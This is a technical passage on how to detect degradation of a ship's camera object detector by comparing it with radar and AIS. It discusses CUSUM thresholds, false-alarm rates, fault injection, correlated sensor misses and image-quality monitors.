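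The total also needs a ceiling. Without one, it would reach about 140 after five hours of degradation at 200 contacts an hour, and would take nearly seven more hours to fall below 12.2 after someone cleaned the lens. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) gives an example with a threshold of 5. The alarm lasted from observation 33 to 86 without a ceiling, but ended at 66 with a ceiling of 10. Resetting the total to zero after each alarm gave four alarms, at observations 33, 37, 49 and 56, which a crew could mistake for four separate faults.

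For the ship, capping the total at 15 would limit the average recovery to about 117 contacts, or 35 minutes, though the same recovery would take nearly ten hours in quiet water. After a recorded cleaning, the crew could reset the total to zero, but the display should mark the camera as untested until enough new contacts have passed. A period without contacts must never end an alarm, because it provides no evidence that the camera has recovered.

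A warning and an automatic action should have different thresholds because a false warning takes someone a few minutes to inspect the lens and the picture, while a false alarm that triggers an action may take a working camera out of use. Ferreira and colleagues make the related point that a monitor that stops a car for every object is too conservative and makes the car much less available.

The program can apply both limits to the same total. In busy water, the table above gives a warning limit of 9.9 for one false warning per 100 hours and an action limit of 14.5 for one false action per 10,000 hours. The warning would come after about 21 minutes and the action after about 31. In quiet water, the limits would be 7.1 and 11.7, and the warning would come nearly three hours before the action, giving an officer time to investigate. An action limit above 12.2 also requires a higher ceiling, perhaps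 17.

### Thresholds from error bounds

Some designs aim for no false alarms by raising an alarm only when a reading exceeds the largest error that a healthy system could produce. The navigation-sensor check of Dhyani and colleagues works this way. They expect their assumed limits on outside forces to hold within specified wind, sea and speed ranges, so the guarantee no longer applies if the wind is stronger than the specified range.

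*Set-Membership Estimation for Fault Diagnosis of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) tests a fault detection method on a simulated autonomous vessel. The method tracks the parameter values that could explain the measurements so far and reports a fault when none remain. It gave several false alarms when it ignored measurement noise. Including bounds on the noise eliminated them, and the method still detected a fault in the right thruster. The simulated noise stayed within those bounds, but a real sensor's noise may not.

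This approach doesn't work for the camera miss rate. A healthy detector that misses 5% of ships could miss any number in a row, though nine in a row is extremely unlikely, so a threshold that guaranteed no false alarms would never trigger. The designer could instead assume a bound, for example that a healthy detector never misses a ship 100 pixels wide for a full minute in daylight. The resulting rule would be fast and simple, but a single unusual ship could disprove the assumption.

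For the bearing residual, it is better to set the threshold from error bounds. Suppose heading error is at most 0.5°, position errors total at most 25 m, or 0.7° at 2 km, and timing adds at most 0.1°. A healthy camera and AIS should then never differ by more than 1.3° at that distance. A single larger difference is enough to show that something is wrong, without waiting for 87 contacts, but it doesn't show whether the camera, the compass or the AIS position is at fault.

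Using the error bound as the alarm limit lowers sensitivity. Ordinary errors may partly cancel a shift in the camera mount, so only a shift of more than 2.6° is certain to exceed the limit. Averaging over many ships can reveal much smaller shifts. If the random error is 0.5° per ship, the average over 25 ships has an error of about 0.1°, so a half-degree shift stands out. However, averaging doesn't remove a constant compass error, and reaching this precision takes 25 ships. A sensible design would use the error bound to catch large shifts immediately and a statistical test to find small ones over time.

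## How often the check misfires

In theory, a CUSUM with the right threshold gives fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours. At sea, the rate also depends on whether the baseline is right, how well the matching works and how independent the misses are. No published sea trial seems to report how often a comparison of camera, radar and AIS raised an alarm about a healthy camera detector or missed a failing one. The nearest evidence comes from a harbour-defence study based on AIS tracks and from agreement checks on cars, but none of it gives false alarms per hour. A designer therefore has to measure the rates on the ship, which takes fairly little effort for missed alarms but a long time for false ones.

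### What the sea trials compared

Marine Link (2026) reported on 22 April that Lloyd's Register, which sets and checks technical standards for ships, had tested Orca AI's camera detector on a small container ship during a five-day Mediterranean voyage. According to Orca AI's *Lloyd's Register live trial confirms AI detection gains at sea*, the voyage covered 828 nautical miles, and every detection was compared with radar, AIS and direct visual observation. These comparisons could be used to calculate a false-alarm rate, but the trial was meant to judge how well the detector finds vessels. Orca AI reports that the detector found small, close targets that traditional equipment did not always show. A disagreement check would count each of these towards the camera-only rate.

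Five days would also have been too short, because even 120 hours of running a check without a false alarm would show only, with 95% confidence, that false alarms occur less than once every 40 hours on average.

The *Report of the Market Survey of Maritime Electro-Optical Sensors and AI Assistance* describes a trial of SEA.AI's system in the German Bight. The trial included a buoy-detection test from ISO 16273, a standard for night-vision equipment. This test also measures whether the camera finds an object, so a ship could pass it even if its camera-failure alarm were useless.

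### A false-alarm rate from harbour traffic

Jon Reifschneider's *When appearance and motion disagree* comes closest to measuring how often such a check misfires at sea. His check flags a vessel that moves too fast for the type a shore camera reports, or that approaches a protected site too quickly. He set the limits using only ordinary traffic. For each vessel type, he chose the speed and the closing rate that would flag 5% of a set of validation encounters, and used a shared limit for types with fewer than 50 such encounters. He then fixed the limits and counted flags on encounters he had not used to set them. The check ran on each vessel once a minute, and a single flag made the whole encounter count as a false alarm.

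| Held-out encounters | Flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All vessels | 37 of 757 | 4.9% |
| Recreational craft | 31 of 253 | 12.3% |
| All other vessels | 6 of 504 | 1.2% |

The overall alarm rate is almost exactly on target, but recreational craft produced all but six of the alarms. Combining the two limits only partly explains this, because the closing-rate limit alone flagged 10.4% of recreational encounters, twice its target. Fishing boats and sailing boats produced no alarms, but they had only 43 and 52 encounters, so their true rates could still be as high as about 7% and 6%. A ship that calibrates its camera check on mixed traffic could also meet its overall target and still get frequent alarms off a yacht harbour.

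The false alarm rate also depends heavily on which encounters are counted. Reifschneider built simulated attacks from tracks that had enough reports and came close enough to the site. On the ordinary encounters behind those tracks, the same speed limit gave 16% false alarms and the closing-rate limit gave 31%, compared with 2.8% and 4.3% across all encounters. Close passes with plenty of data are also the ones that matter most to a ship.

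Using one limit for all vessel types redistributed false alarms more than it reduced them. A shared speed limit lowered the overall rate from 2.8% to 2.0%, but a shared closing-rate limit raised it from 4.3% to 5.1%, because it flagged 12 of 151 ferry encounters. Running both checks together produced a false-alarm rate below the sum of their separate rates, because 16 of the speed check's 21 false alarms were also false alarms of the closing-rate check. Dividing the false-alarm allowance equally among ten tests is therefore cautious when the tests react to the same events.

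None of these percentages is a rate per hour. A ship that met 12 vessels an hour and wrongly flagged 4.9% of them would get a false alarm every 1.7 hours. To stay below one per 1,000 hours in the same traffic, it could wrongly flag at most one encounter in 12,000. Guards who must judge each approaching boat may accept the higher rate, but it is too high for a check on the camera's health, which has to gather evidence over many vessels before it raises an alarm.

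The study also tested the check under easier conditions than it would face on a ship. It used AIS tracks from one week in June 2023 off the United States in place of radar, so the data contain no wave echoes and no boats without AIS. Reifschneider took the vessel types from AIS and assumed that every camera detection was already matched to the right track. The study therefore leaves out the false alarms that camera errors and matching errors would cause on a ship.

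### Agreement checks on cars

Researchers have compared cameras with lidar on cars for longer than they have compared cameras with radar and AIS at sea. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (Kang and colleagues, 2020) describes short programs that flag suspicious outputs of neural networks. One of them, 11 lines long without its helper functions, flagged disagreements between the vehicle boxes of a lidar detector and a camera detector. The researchers drew 50 flagged examples at random and found a real error in 98% of them, but an error in a detector's output does not necessarily mean that the camera has failed.

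That figure is the check's precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Precision depends on how common errors are, and the camera detector in this test was very weak, with a mean average precision of 10.6%. Most scenes probably contained a mistake, so a program that flagged scenes at random would also have been right much of the time. Precision also leaves out the errors the check missed. And each alarm concerned a single wrong output, whereas a ship's operator needs to know whether the detector has become worse.

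Geissler and colleagues (2020) came closer to that question in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*. They simulated roadside sensors and injected lasting faults into one sensor at a time. For each sensor they calculated a miss ratio, which is similar to the camera miss rate, and an unexpected-observation rate, which is the share of the sensor's reports that lay outside its unobstructed view. At a road junction watched by two lidars, they blocked part of one lidar's view, as a splash of mud would. A large enough blockage raised that lidar's miss ratio.

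A different fault showed most clearly in the miss ratios of the healthy sensors. When the researchers made one radar accept objects on too little evidence, its neighbours' miss ratios rose because they could not confirm the false objects. Similarly, if an update set the minimum score for a ship's camera too low, the camera would report vessels that did not exist, and the radar would seem to be missing them.

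The method diagnoses a fault when the 95% confidence interval of a measure no longer overlaps the interval from fault-free operation. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but with normally distributed errors and equally wide intervals, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 0.6% of comparisons, or 5% if the baseline is known exactly. At one comparison every 370 seconds, the length of the junction simulation, each measure on each sensor would produce a false alarm every 2 to 18 hours. A 95% interval is therefore far too narrow for an alarm that runs all day.

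Later work has moved towards real vehicles without supplying the missing rate. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a function monitor, a program that compares the object lists from a camera detector and a lidar detector and reports whether they agree. They tried it on a stationary model car, one eighth of full size, in three laboratory scenes:

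- a wooden dummy outside the zone that the monitor checks, which it correctly ignored;
- the dummy inside the zone, placed so that only the lidar detected it, which it reported as inconsistent;
- a traffic light that both sensors detected, which it reported as consistent.

The monitor was right all three times, but even a monitor that is wrong 63% of the time would get that result in one of every 20 such tests. In the second scene, the camera was healthy but badly placed to detect the dummy, so on a ship that alarm would be false. The two detectors also used the same network design, and the distances came from the lidar's measurements. Both choices make agreement easier than it would be between independent channels.

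In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved the monitor to a full-size Volkswagen in a car park. They stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera detector classified it as a truck, the lidar detector found no vehicle, and the Volkswagen made an emergency stop as the box entered its safety zone. The alarm correctly flagged a real camera error. The researchers call the test qualitative and plan to measure performance on public roads.

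Both versions of the monitor compare only objects close to the car's path. The 2026 paper explains that comparing everything would produce frequent mismatches that don't affect safety. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) shows how frequent mismatches are. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the same recorded drives and checked each against 187,544 labelled objects. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

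| Distance from the car | Camera misses, among objects lidar found | Lidar misses, among objects the camera found | Objects found by only one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 16% | 13% | 24% |
| 10–30 m | 33% | 20% | 34% |
| 30–50 m | 47% | 20% | 35% |
| Over 50 m | 50% | 17% | 23% |
| All distances | 37% | 19% | 31% |

These disagreements occurred without any injected fault. If they were independent, a scene with ten objects would contain at least one 98% of the time, so an alarm triggered by any single disagreement would almost always be on. The miss rate also depends on the type of traffic, as well as the distance. The camera missed 27% of the cars that lidar found but 46% of the bicycles, so driving from a motorway into a city centre could raise the miss rate with no change in the camera.

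These percentages show how often healthy detectors can disagree, but they don't carry over to ships. Cao and colleagues counted an object as found only if the detector's box overlapped the true one when seen from above, so a camera that found a car but misjudged its distance scored a miss. A ship pairs detections by bearing, so an error in distance alone would not count as a miss.

### When most alarms are false

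Most of a check's alarms can be false even if it catches nearly every camera failure. Suppose the camera detector degrades once per 500 hours, and the check detects 90% of these degradations but raises one false alarm per 100 hours. In 1,000 hours, the detector degrades twice and the crew gets an average of 1.8 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about 15% of the alarms are true.

In general, if $r$ is the number of degradations per hour, $d$ the share that the check detects and $f$ the number of false alarms per hour, the share of true alarms is

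$$\frac{r\,d}{r\,d + f}$$

The table keeps $d$ at 90% and varies the other two.

| One false alarm per | One degradation per 500 hours | One degradation per 5,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 15% true | 2% true |
| 500 hours | 47% true | 8% true |
| 1,000 hours | 64% true | 15% true |
| 10,000 hours | 95% true | 64% true |

Making the check more sensitive barely increases the share of alarms that are true. In the first example, detecting every degradation instead of 90% of them raises that share from 15% to 17%. Reducing false alarms to one per 556 hours raises it to 50%.

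Good maintenance raises the share of alarms that are false. If a crew cleans the lens every morning, the camera will degrade less often, but false alarms will continue at the same rate.

Few operators will know $r$ for their own ships in advance. Estimating it early is useful, even from a cleaning log, because without it nobody can tell whether one false alarm per 1,000 hours is good enough. It also helps to log separately the false camera alarms that led the crew to a badly adjusted radar or a failed AIS receiver, since these still count as false alarms but may be useful to the crew.

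### Replaying logged voyages

The easiest way to count false alarms is to run the finished check on recorded voyages. The program reads the raw detection lists, radar tracks and AIS messages as if they were arriving live, and the designer counts the alarms. An alarm can be counted as false only if someone inspected the camera before and after the voyage, as was done for the baseline.

The voyages used to count misfires must be different from those used to set the baseline and the threshold. Different images from the same voyages aren't enough. Similarly, Reifschneider built several simulated attacks from each recorded trip but counted each trip only once when calculating the confidence intervals. Replaying 1,000 hours of recordings in three different orders still provides only 1,000 hours of evidence.

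The recordings used to set the alarm threshold have to be long enough to include the normal variation. In the sea trial by Dagdilelis and colleagues, the difference between the satellite position and the position from radar and chart became steadier during the first 20 minutes. At about 35 minutes its spread suddenly increased, although nothing was wrong. A threshold set on the first 20 minutes would probably have given a false alarm at that point.

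Replay is much more useful if the ship stores the images as well as the detection lists, because a new version of the detector can then be run on old voyages. A ship that stores only the lists has to start collecting again after every software update that changes the detections. One image per second for 1,000 hours is 3.6 million images, or 3.6 terabytes at 1 megabyte each.

### Injecting faults

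Real camera degradations are too rare to use for measuring how often the check misses one. At one per 500 hours, 30 would take 15,000 hours to collect, so the designer has to create degradations artificially.

How severe they should be depends on what the ship's collision-avoidance software can tolerate. Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements*, show a way to find out. They added random errors to the position of another ship in a simulator and ran each encounter 1,000 times at every error level. In a crossing encounter, the average closest distance between the ships fell from 358 m to about 330 m once the standard deviation of the error reached 8 m. In a head-on encounter, it fell only from 374 m to about 365 m, at errors above 15 m. The simulator was simple, with calm open water and no land. But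 the same procedure would work with missing ships instead of misplaced ones, and would show what miss rate the software can tolerate.

The quickest fault to inject is a dropped detection. If a healthy detector misses 5% of contacts, deleting 15.8% of its remaining detections raises the miss rate to 20%. But suppose the check scores each encounter once and counts a miss when the detector reported the vessel in fewer than half of the images. Deleting that share of detections at random, image by image, will then almost never turn a hit into a miss, so the check won't raise an alarm. The designer will blame the check, when in fact the scoring removed the fault before the check could test for it. Deleting whole encounters, or every detection in one part of the image for an hour, is closer to what salt or glare does.

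Altering the images tests more of the system. The designer can use the haze formula to fade stored images by a chosen amount, and can roughly imitate dried salt with a blotchy mask that reduces contrast equally at every distance. The designer then runs the detector on the altered images and records how much its miss rate rises. That rise determines whether the alteration counts as a degradation. If the detector still finds 95% of the ships through a dirty lens, the check should not raise an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues note that a monitor's performance may vary from one threat to another. Results for haze are therefore a poor guide to performance with a shifted mount or an unfamiliar type of vessel, and each needs its own test.

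Faults can also occur together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) classifies camera, lidar and radar faults and provides software for injecting them. It warns that detectors designed for single faults may miss combined ones. At sea, spray might land on the lens while rain clutters the radar. The program may then drop the doubtful radar tracks from the count and lose the evidence that the camera has failed.

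Imitation dirt may differ from real dirt in ways that affect a neural network. A physical test on a spare camera beside the main one would settle this. The crew can let salt water dry on a glass plate in front of the spare camera and compare its detections with the main camera's for a day, while the main camera stays in service.

Each injected fault should start at a random moment, and the test needs a deadline for detecting it. In the worked CUSUM example, detection took 87 contacts on average, but by a standard approximation about one in ten detections would take more than 140, or 42 minutes at 200 contacts an hour. With 12 contacts an hour and the lower threshold for quiet water, one in ten would take more than about nine hours. Without a deadline, "detects 90% of degradations" could describe either case, and a ship may have several close encounters in nine hours.

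### Labelled samples and references off the ship

Replay and injection both rely on radar and AIS to establish which vessels were there. A human labeller can check this on a random sample of recordings. BSH, Germany's maritime and hydrographic agency, sorts a detector's results into the usual categories of correct detections, false detections and omitted objects. Sorting the sample this way gives the detector's real miss rate, including boats that radar and AIS also missed, as long as they are visible in the image. The labeller should mark the vessels before seeing the detector's boxes and without knowing whether the check raised an alarm, since either would influence how they judge a doubtful case.

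Labelling only the alarms gives precision, as in Kang and colleagues' test. Finding missed alarms also requires checking hours without alarms, most of which will be uneventful. If the detector was degraded during 1% of those hours, a random sample of 300 would contain about three degraded ones. It is more efficient to take extra samples from hours when the CUSUM total was high but below the threshold, and to correct for the uneven sampling when calculating the rate.

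The sample should include the pairing of detections with contacts for each camera separately, because an average over all the cameras would hide a bad one. On the worst camera in the study by Gülsoylu and colleagues, only 24.48% of the links to AIS were right. That camera panned, stood furthest from the river and had no rain cover. If every failed link left a vessel unmatched, a detector that really missed 10% of vessels would appear to miss 78% on that camera.

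Cameras on land can provide a check that doesn't rely on the ship's own sensors. *Increasing the resilience of MASS remote pilot’s situational awareness using land-based sensors* (2025), a study from the Technical University of Denmark, used stereo cameras, which judge distance by comparing two views. The researchers estimated a ship's path from the shore images and compared it with the path from the ship's satellite compass. They used interval analysis, which gives each position a range of possible values and reveals a contradiction when two ranges don't overlap. To test the method, they added artificial errors to the ship's data and checked whether the method could detect them.

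The study tested a satellite compass, so it did not measure how often a camera check misfires, but its design suits that purpose well. Researchers could take a ferry that passes the same shore station every day and compare its camera's detections with the vessels that the station detects, including small boats that carry no AIS and give a weak radar echo. The comparison would cover only that stretch of water, and fog would affect the cameras both on land and on board.

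Satellite loggers on the other vessels also work in fog. Larsen and Mathiassen put a precise logger on every moving target vessel in their trials and a high-grade inertial navigation system on their own boat. Accurate positions for a few cooperating boats are enough to measure the distance at which the camera detector starts to report a small craft, but they don't cover the variety of ordinary traffic. Dagdilelis and colleagues had no independent reference at sea and fitted their radar model by treating the satellite position as true, although their check is meant to verify that position. This is safe only if satellite navigation worked properly throughout the recording.

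### Metrics and the hours needed for proof

| Metric | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | separate alarms per 1,000 hours with a healthy camera | replay, normal operation |
| Time under false alarm | share of healthy hours during which an alarm was on | replay, normal operation |
| Detection rate | share of degradations that raised an alarm before the deadline | injection |
| Detection delay | median and slowest tenth, in contacts and in hours | injection |
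| Precision | share of alarms that were true | normal operation |
| Time without evidence | share of hours with too few contacts to test the camera | replay |

Time under false alarm belongs in the list because one false alarm can last for hours in quiet water. Precision has to be measured in normal operation, because test designers can make it as high as they like by injecting faults more often. Each figure needs the counts behind it and a breakdown by light, type of water and type of vessel. Without the breakdown, an overall figure of 4.9% can hide a result like Reifschneider's 12.3%.

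Testing for missed alarms takes a few dozen cases. To show with 95% confidence that the check detects at least 90% of a given kind of degradation, the designer needs to inject 29 independent cases, and the check has to detect all of them. If it misses one, the designer needs 46 cases in total, and if it misses two, 61.

False alarms take much longer. If they occur at random at a constant rate $f$, the chance of getting none in $T$ hours is $e^{-fT}$. This falls to 5% when $fT$ is about 3, so

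$$T \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the check raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a ship needs 3,000 hours (125 days) of continuous operation without a false alarm, and longer if one occurs.

| False alarms during the test | Hours needed to show fewer than one per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,750 |

A check that only just meets the target has a 95% chance of failing the 3,000-hour test by raising at least one false alarm. A check that averages 3,000 hours between false alarms still passes only 37% of the time. The CUSUM in the worked example, with its cautious threshold of 12.2, should average about 18,000 hours between false alarms if its assumptions hold. It would then pass 85% of the time, so the cautious threshold also makes it easier to prove that the check meets the target.

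Showing that the check meets the stricter limit for automatic action, one false alarm per 10,000 hours, takes 30,000 alarm-free hours. That is nearly three and a half years for one ship, or 125 days for ten ships sailing at the same time. Pooling hours across ships is reasonable if they carry the same cameras, detector version and check, and work in similar waters. A software update restarts the count unless the ships have kept images to replay. Løvoll and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to get enough test coverage from real operations alone, particularly at sea, where ships and their equipment are often built to order. Simulation can add rare situations, but it includes only the causes of false alarms its designers thought of.

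The hours also have to contain enough traffic. Suppose a ship completes its 3,000 alarm-free hours in quiet water, with 12 contacts an hour. The check has then scored 36,000 contacts without a false alarm, which puts the false alarm rate below one per 12,000 contacts. If the ship moves to a strait with 200 contacts an hour and keeps the same threshold, that limit is equivalent to one false alarm every 60 hours.

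## Failures the check cannot see

The disagreement check counts only objects that at least one channel reports. It can therefore miss a failing camera detector when no other vessel is in range, when radar and AIS miss the same objects as the camera, or when an outdated image still matches the radar and AIS reports. Monitors that examine the camera alone detect some of these failures.

### An empty sea and a frozen picture

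In mid-ocean the camera miss rate can be undefined for many hours, and in sparse traffic a moderate degradation can go undetected for days. Salt can build up on the lens during that time without changing any count. The detector then goes untested until a ship appears that it should report.

A frozen picture is harder to notice. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* includes a camera fault that repeats the last good image. On a ship, the detector would keep reporting the vessels in that image. A ferry crossing at 12 knots 2 km away would leave a 1.5° matching gate within nine seconds, so the check would soon record a miss. But a ship on a collision course stays on nearly the same bearing, so its old detection would keep matching its radar echo as it approached. A frozen image of empty water would also match an empty sea. Comparing successive images detects the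 freeze, because sensor noise makes live images differ slightly even when nothing moves.

### Objects that only the camera could find

A kayak, a person in the water and a drifting log carry no AIS, and radar may not detect them either. Pieper, Bogner and colleagues explain in *Analysis of 3D LiDAR and 1D FMCW Radar Effectiveness for Distance Estimation* that the strength of a radar echo depends mainly on an object's material and size, so small objects and wooden structures are hard to detect. If radar and the camera detector both miss a kayak, neither disagreement rate changes.

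Missing such objects can make the detector appear to improve. Suppose it makes 100 detections in a day, and radar or AIS supports 80 of them. Of the other 20, 15 are real small objects and 5 are false. If a software update makes the detector miss all 15 small objects, the camera-only rate falls from 20% to 6%, and a check that looks only for a rise finds no problem. An unexplained fall should therefore prompt an inspection too. The fall will be visible only where small objects are common, so testing whether the detector can detect people and debris requires labelled recordings or trials with a dummy in the water.

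### When camera and radar miss the same vessels

Suppose camera and radar each miss 10% of vessels. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they always miss the same vessels, both miss 10%. For two channels with the same miss rate $p$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between their misses,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

The table applies this to 1,000 vessels without AIS. Radar tracks 900 of them in every row, and the camera misses 100.

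| Correlation | Missed by both | Camera misses that the check counts | Measured camera miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 63 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 64 | 36 | 4% |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The count omits vessels that both the camera and the radar miss, so the camera appears better the more often the two miss the same vessels. The latent-class estimates described earlier can go wrong for the same reason.

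An object's size and distance are likely causes of failure that different sensors share. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that both influence camera and lidar detectors on cars, although they generally affect the camera more. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar may both miss because their software has difficulty separating them from the background. According to the framework, using different types of sensor reduces shared causes but can't eliminate them.

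Rain is another, though sources differ on how much it affects radar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026), a driving study, left its radar data unchanged in simulated rain because earlier studies had found negligible effects. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) reports that rain affects radar more than other weather does, mainly because raindrops are often similar in size to the millimetre waves that these radars use. Marine radar uses waves of about 3 or 10 cm, so it should suffer less. *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation* (2026) models the loss with a standard formula:

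$$\gamma = k R^{\alpha}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the loss in decibels per kilometre, $R$ is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, and $k$ and $\alpha$ depend on the radar's frequency. With the usual coefficients, rain falling at 50 mm an hour removes roughly half the power of an X-band echo from 1 km away, and almost none of an S-band echo. Rain also produces echoes that can hide a small boat. Water can collect on the radar's cover as well as on the camera lens.

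Suppose that in clear weather the camera and radar each miss 10 of 100 boats without AIS, independently of each other. The camera's miss rate measured against radar is then 10%, the same as its true miss rate. In heavy rain the camera misses 40 boats, and radar misses 30 of those 40 and no others. Radar now tracks 70 boats, of which the camera misses 10, so the measured rate rises only to 14% although the true rate is 40%.

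Weather barely affects AIS, as Liu and colleagues note in their review of restricted visibility, so comparing the camera with AIS alone would show the full rise for ships that transmit. For boats that don't transmit, a sudden drop in the number of radar tracks when the rain starts is a useful warning.

### Detectors trained on AIS-labelled images

Training on AIS-derived labels can also teach the camera detector to miss boats that have no AIS match. Gülsoylu and colleagues suggest that their method of matching AIS messages to vessels in images could help label training data automatically, which is much cheaper than labelling by hand. But if a developer labels only the vessels with an AIS match, every other boat in the image counts as background, and training penalises the network for detecting it.

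More than a quarter of vessels, the share in Holst and colleagues' river sample, can be unlabelled. *Ship Detection in SAR Images with Human-in-the-Loop* (2024) matched AIS data to only 2,014 of the 3,783 ships in 30 satellite radar images, partly because AIS coverage was incomplete. Training on the matched ships alone would have treated the other 47% as background. The unlabelled share may be quite different in images taken from a ship.

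On board, such a detector would do well on ships with AIS, so the camera–AIS comparison would show a low miss rate. Radar tracks without AIS could reveal the problem, unless the designer assumed that most of them were wave echoes. Labelling the training images by hand avoids the problem. For their ship dataset, Liang and colleagues had several people label every image independently, checked the labels against each other and had experts inspect a random sample. A buyer should ask the supplier how the training images were labelled, particularly those showing boats without AIS.

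### Redundant networks make related errors

A second neural network could check the first when radar and AIS show nothing, but it may make many of the same errors. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and simple photographs, then measured the correlation between each pair's errors. When both networks were trained on the same images, the correlation was 0.71 for letters and about 0.73 for photographs. Separate training images reduced it to about 0.58 and 0.65, while a different network design or different starting weights made almost no difference.

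The researchers also trained networks with a penalty for making the same errors. The strongest penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy on letters fell from over 91% to about 72%. Showing five networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit worked better, with an average correlation of about 0.25. According to the paper, these results don't directly apply to sensors as different as camera, lidar and radar.

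Later work found the same problem in larger object-detection networks. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran several detectors on images from a driving simulator and counted both misses and false detections as errors. The first detector, YOLOv8n, got 19.4% of objects wrong on average. The table shows how many errors both versions still shared when a second camera or a second network was added.

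| Second source | Errors common to both |
|---|---|
| Same network, camera 30 cm to the side | 15.5% |
| Newer network from the same family, same camera | 14.5% |
| Network of a different design, same camera | 9.6% |

If the errors had been independent, fewer than 4% would have been common to both in each case. Even five networks of different designs were all wrong on the same 4.4% of objects. A second camera running the same network is therefore a weak check on a ship's first camera. A different design helped considerably, unlike in the 2021 experiments.

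A designer can measure the correlation from a labelled sample. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) describes this for freight trains with two camera channels on separate processors and power supplies. Bad weather remains an unavoidable shared cause of errors, and the design relies on at least one channel recognising it. For the remaining errors, the paper proposes a chi-square test, which compares the number of joint errors with the number expected if the errors were independent. In the earlier example of 1,000 vessels, the expected number is 10 joint misses. With 37, the test statistic is $n\rho^2 = 1000 \times 0.3^2 = 90$, far above the usual limit of 3.84. The labels have to come from people or from position loggers on the vessels, because radar can't provide labels for vessels it missed.

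### Monitors that work without radar or AIS contacts

| Monitor | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image quality | haze, salt, spray, blur, frozen images | unfamiliar vessels, bad software updates | thresholds for different light and weather |
| Unfamiliar input | weather or scenes absent from training | errors on ordinary images | a second network, or access to the detector's internal activity |
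| Confidence | gradual weakening while vessels are in view | vessels never detected, confident errors | several runs per image for the better methods |
| Persistence | detections that flicker or vanish | objects never detected | tracking objects in the camera images |
| Charted objects | faults that affect buoys or lighthouses | faults specific to ships | an accurate chart and position; coastal waters only |

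#### Image quality and the horizon

The program can measure contrast as the spread of brightness across the image, and blur as a loss of sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. It compares both with values recorded through a clean lens in similar light. Ferreira and colleagues report that such methods are good at finding sensor defects and changes in light or weather, and that researchers have used them to find water droplets in driving images. They are poor at recognising unfamiliar objects. They can also mislead at sea, because a grey sea under a grey sky has little contrast even through a clean lens.

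The horizon is a clearer target. From a camera 12.5 m above the water, it is about 12.6 km away. By a standard rule, visibility $V$ is the distance at which only 2% of an object's contrast remains, so the share of contrast left at distance $d$ is

$$t = e^{-3.912\,d/V}$$

If the horizon is visible, the visibility $V$ is roughly 12.6 km or more, and a hull at 2 km keeps at least about 54% of its contrast. The horizon also crosses the whole image, so a gap in it can show which part of the lens is dirty, unless land or a ship covers it there. A missing horizon is weaker evidence of a problem. In 5 km visibility the horizon is hidden, but a boat at 1 km still keeps 46% of its contrast. On a dark night, the horizon may not be visible at all.

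A designer has to find out how much loss of quality the detector can tolerate. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) aims to estimate how degraded a car's camera and radar data are, which it describes as a new task for 3D camera–radar datasets. On a ship, the salted glass plate described earlier could show the contrast at which the detector starts to miss vessels. Contrast below that level should trigger its own warning. Like every other camera measurement, contrast should not be used in the expected-visible test.

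#### Tests for unfamiliar images

One method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The reconstruction is worse for images unlike the training data, so a large error suggests that the image is unfamiliar. Other methods compare activity inside the camera detector with activity recorded during training. These methods reflect more closely what the detector has learned, but they need more computing and require the supplier to provide access to the detector's internals.

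Ferreira and colleagues found conflicting results across this research. In their own earlier study, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the original papers. Methods are commonly compared at a threshold that accepts 95% of valid images. At one image per second, that threshold would flag 180 valid images an hour, so a ship would need one that rejects far fewer valid images, or an average over many images.

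These tests may also miss an unfamiliar ship. A 100 m vessel seen from the side at 2 km covers perhaps 0.1% of a 1920 by 1080 image, so it changes the overall reconstruction error very little. Unusual fog or light affects the whole image, so it should be easier to detect.

*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) used learned models to predict whether a vessel's own motion was about to enter an unfamiliar state. The method beat two alternatives in most tests, but its performance varied between vessels and noise conditions. A camera monitor may therefore need tuning for each ship.

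#### Confidence and persistence

Missed ships get no confidence score, but the scores of reported ships may fall as salt builds up. A program can track the average score for vessels of similar width in the image, including those without radar or AIS support. However, Ferreira and colleagues report that score-based monitors seem worse at finding errors than unfamiliar inputs. Monte Carlo dropout, a more elaborate method, runs the network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary. Ten runs take about ten times the computing of one.

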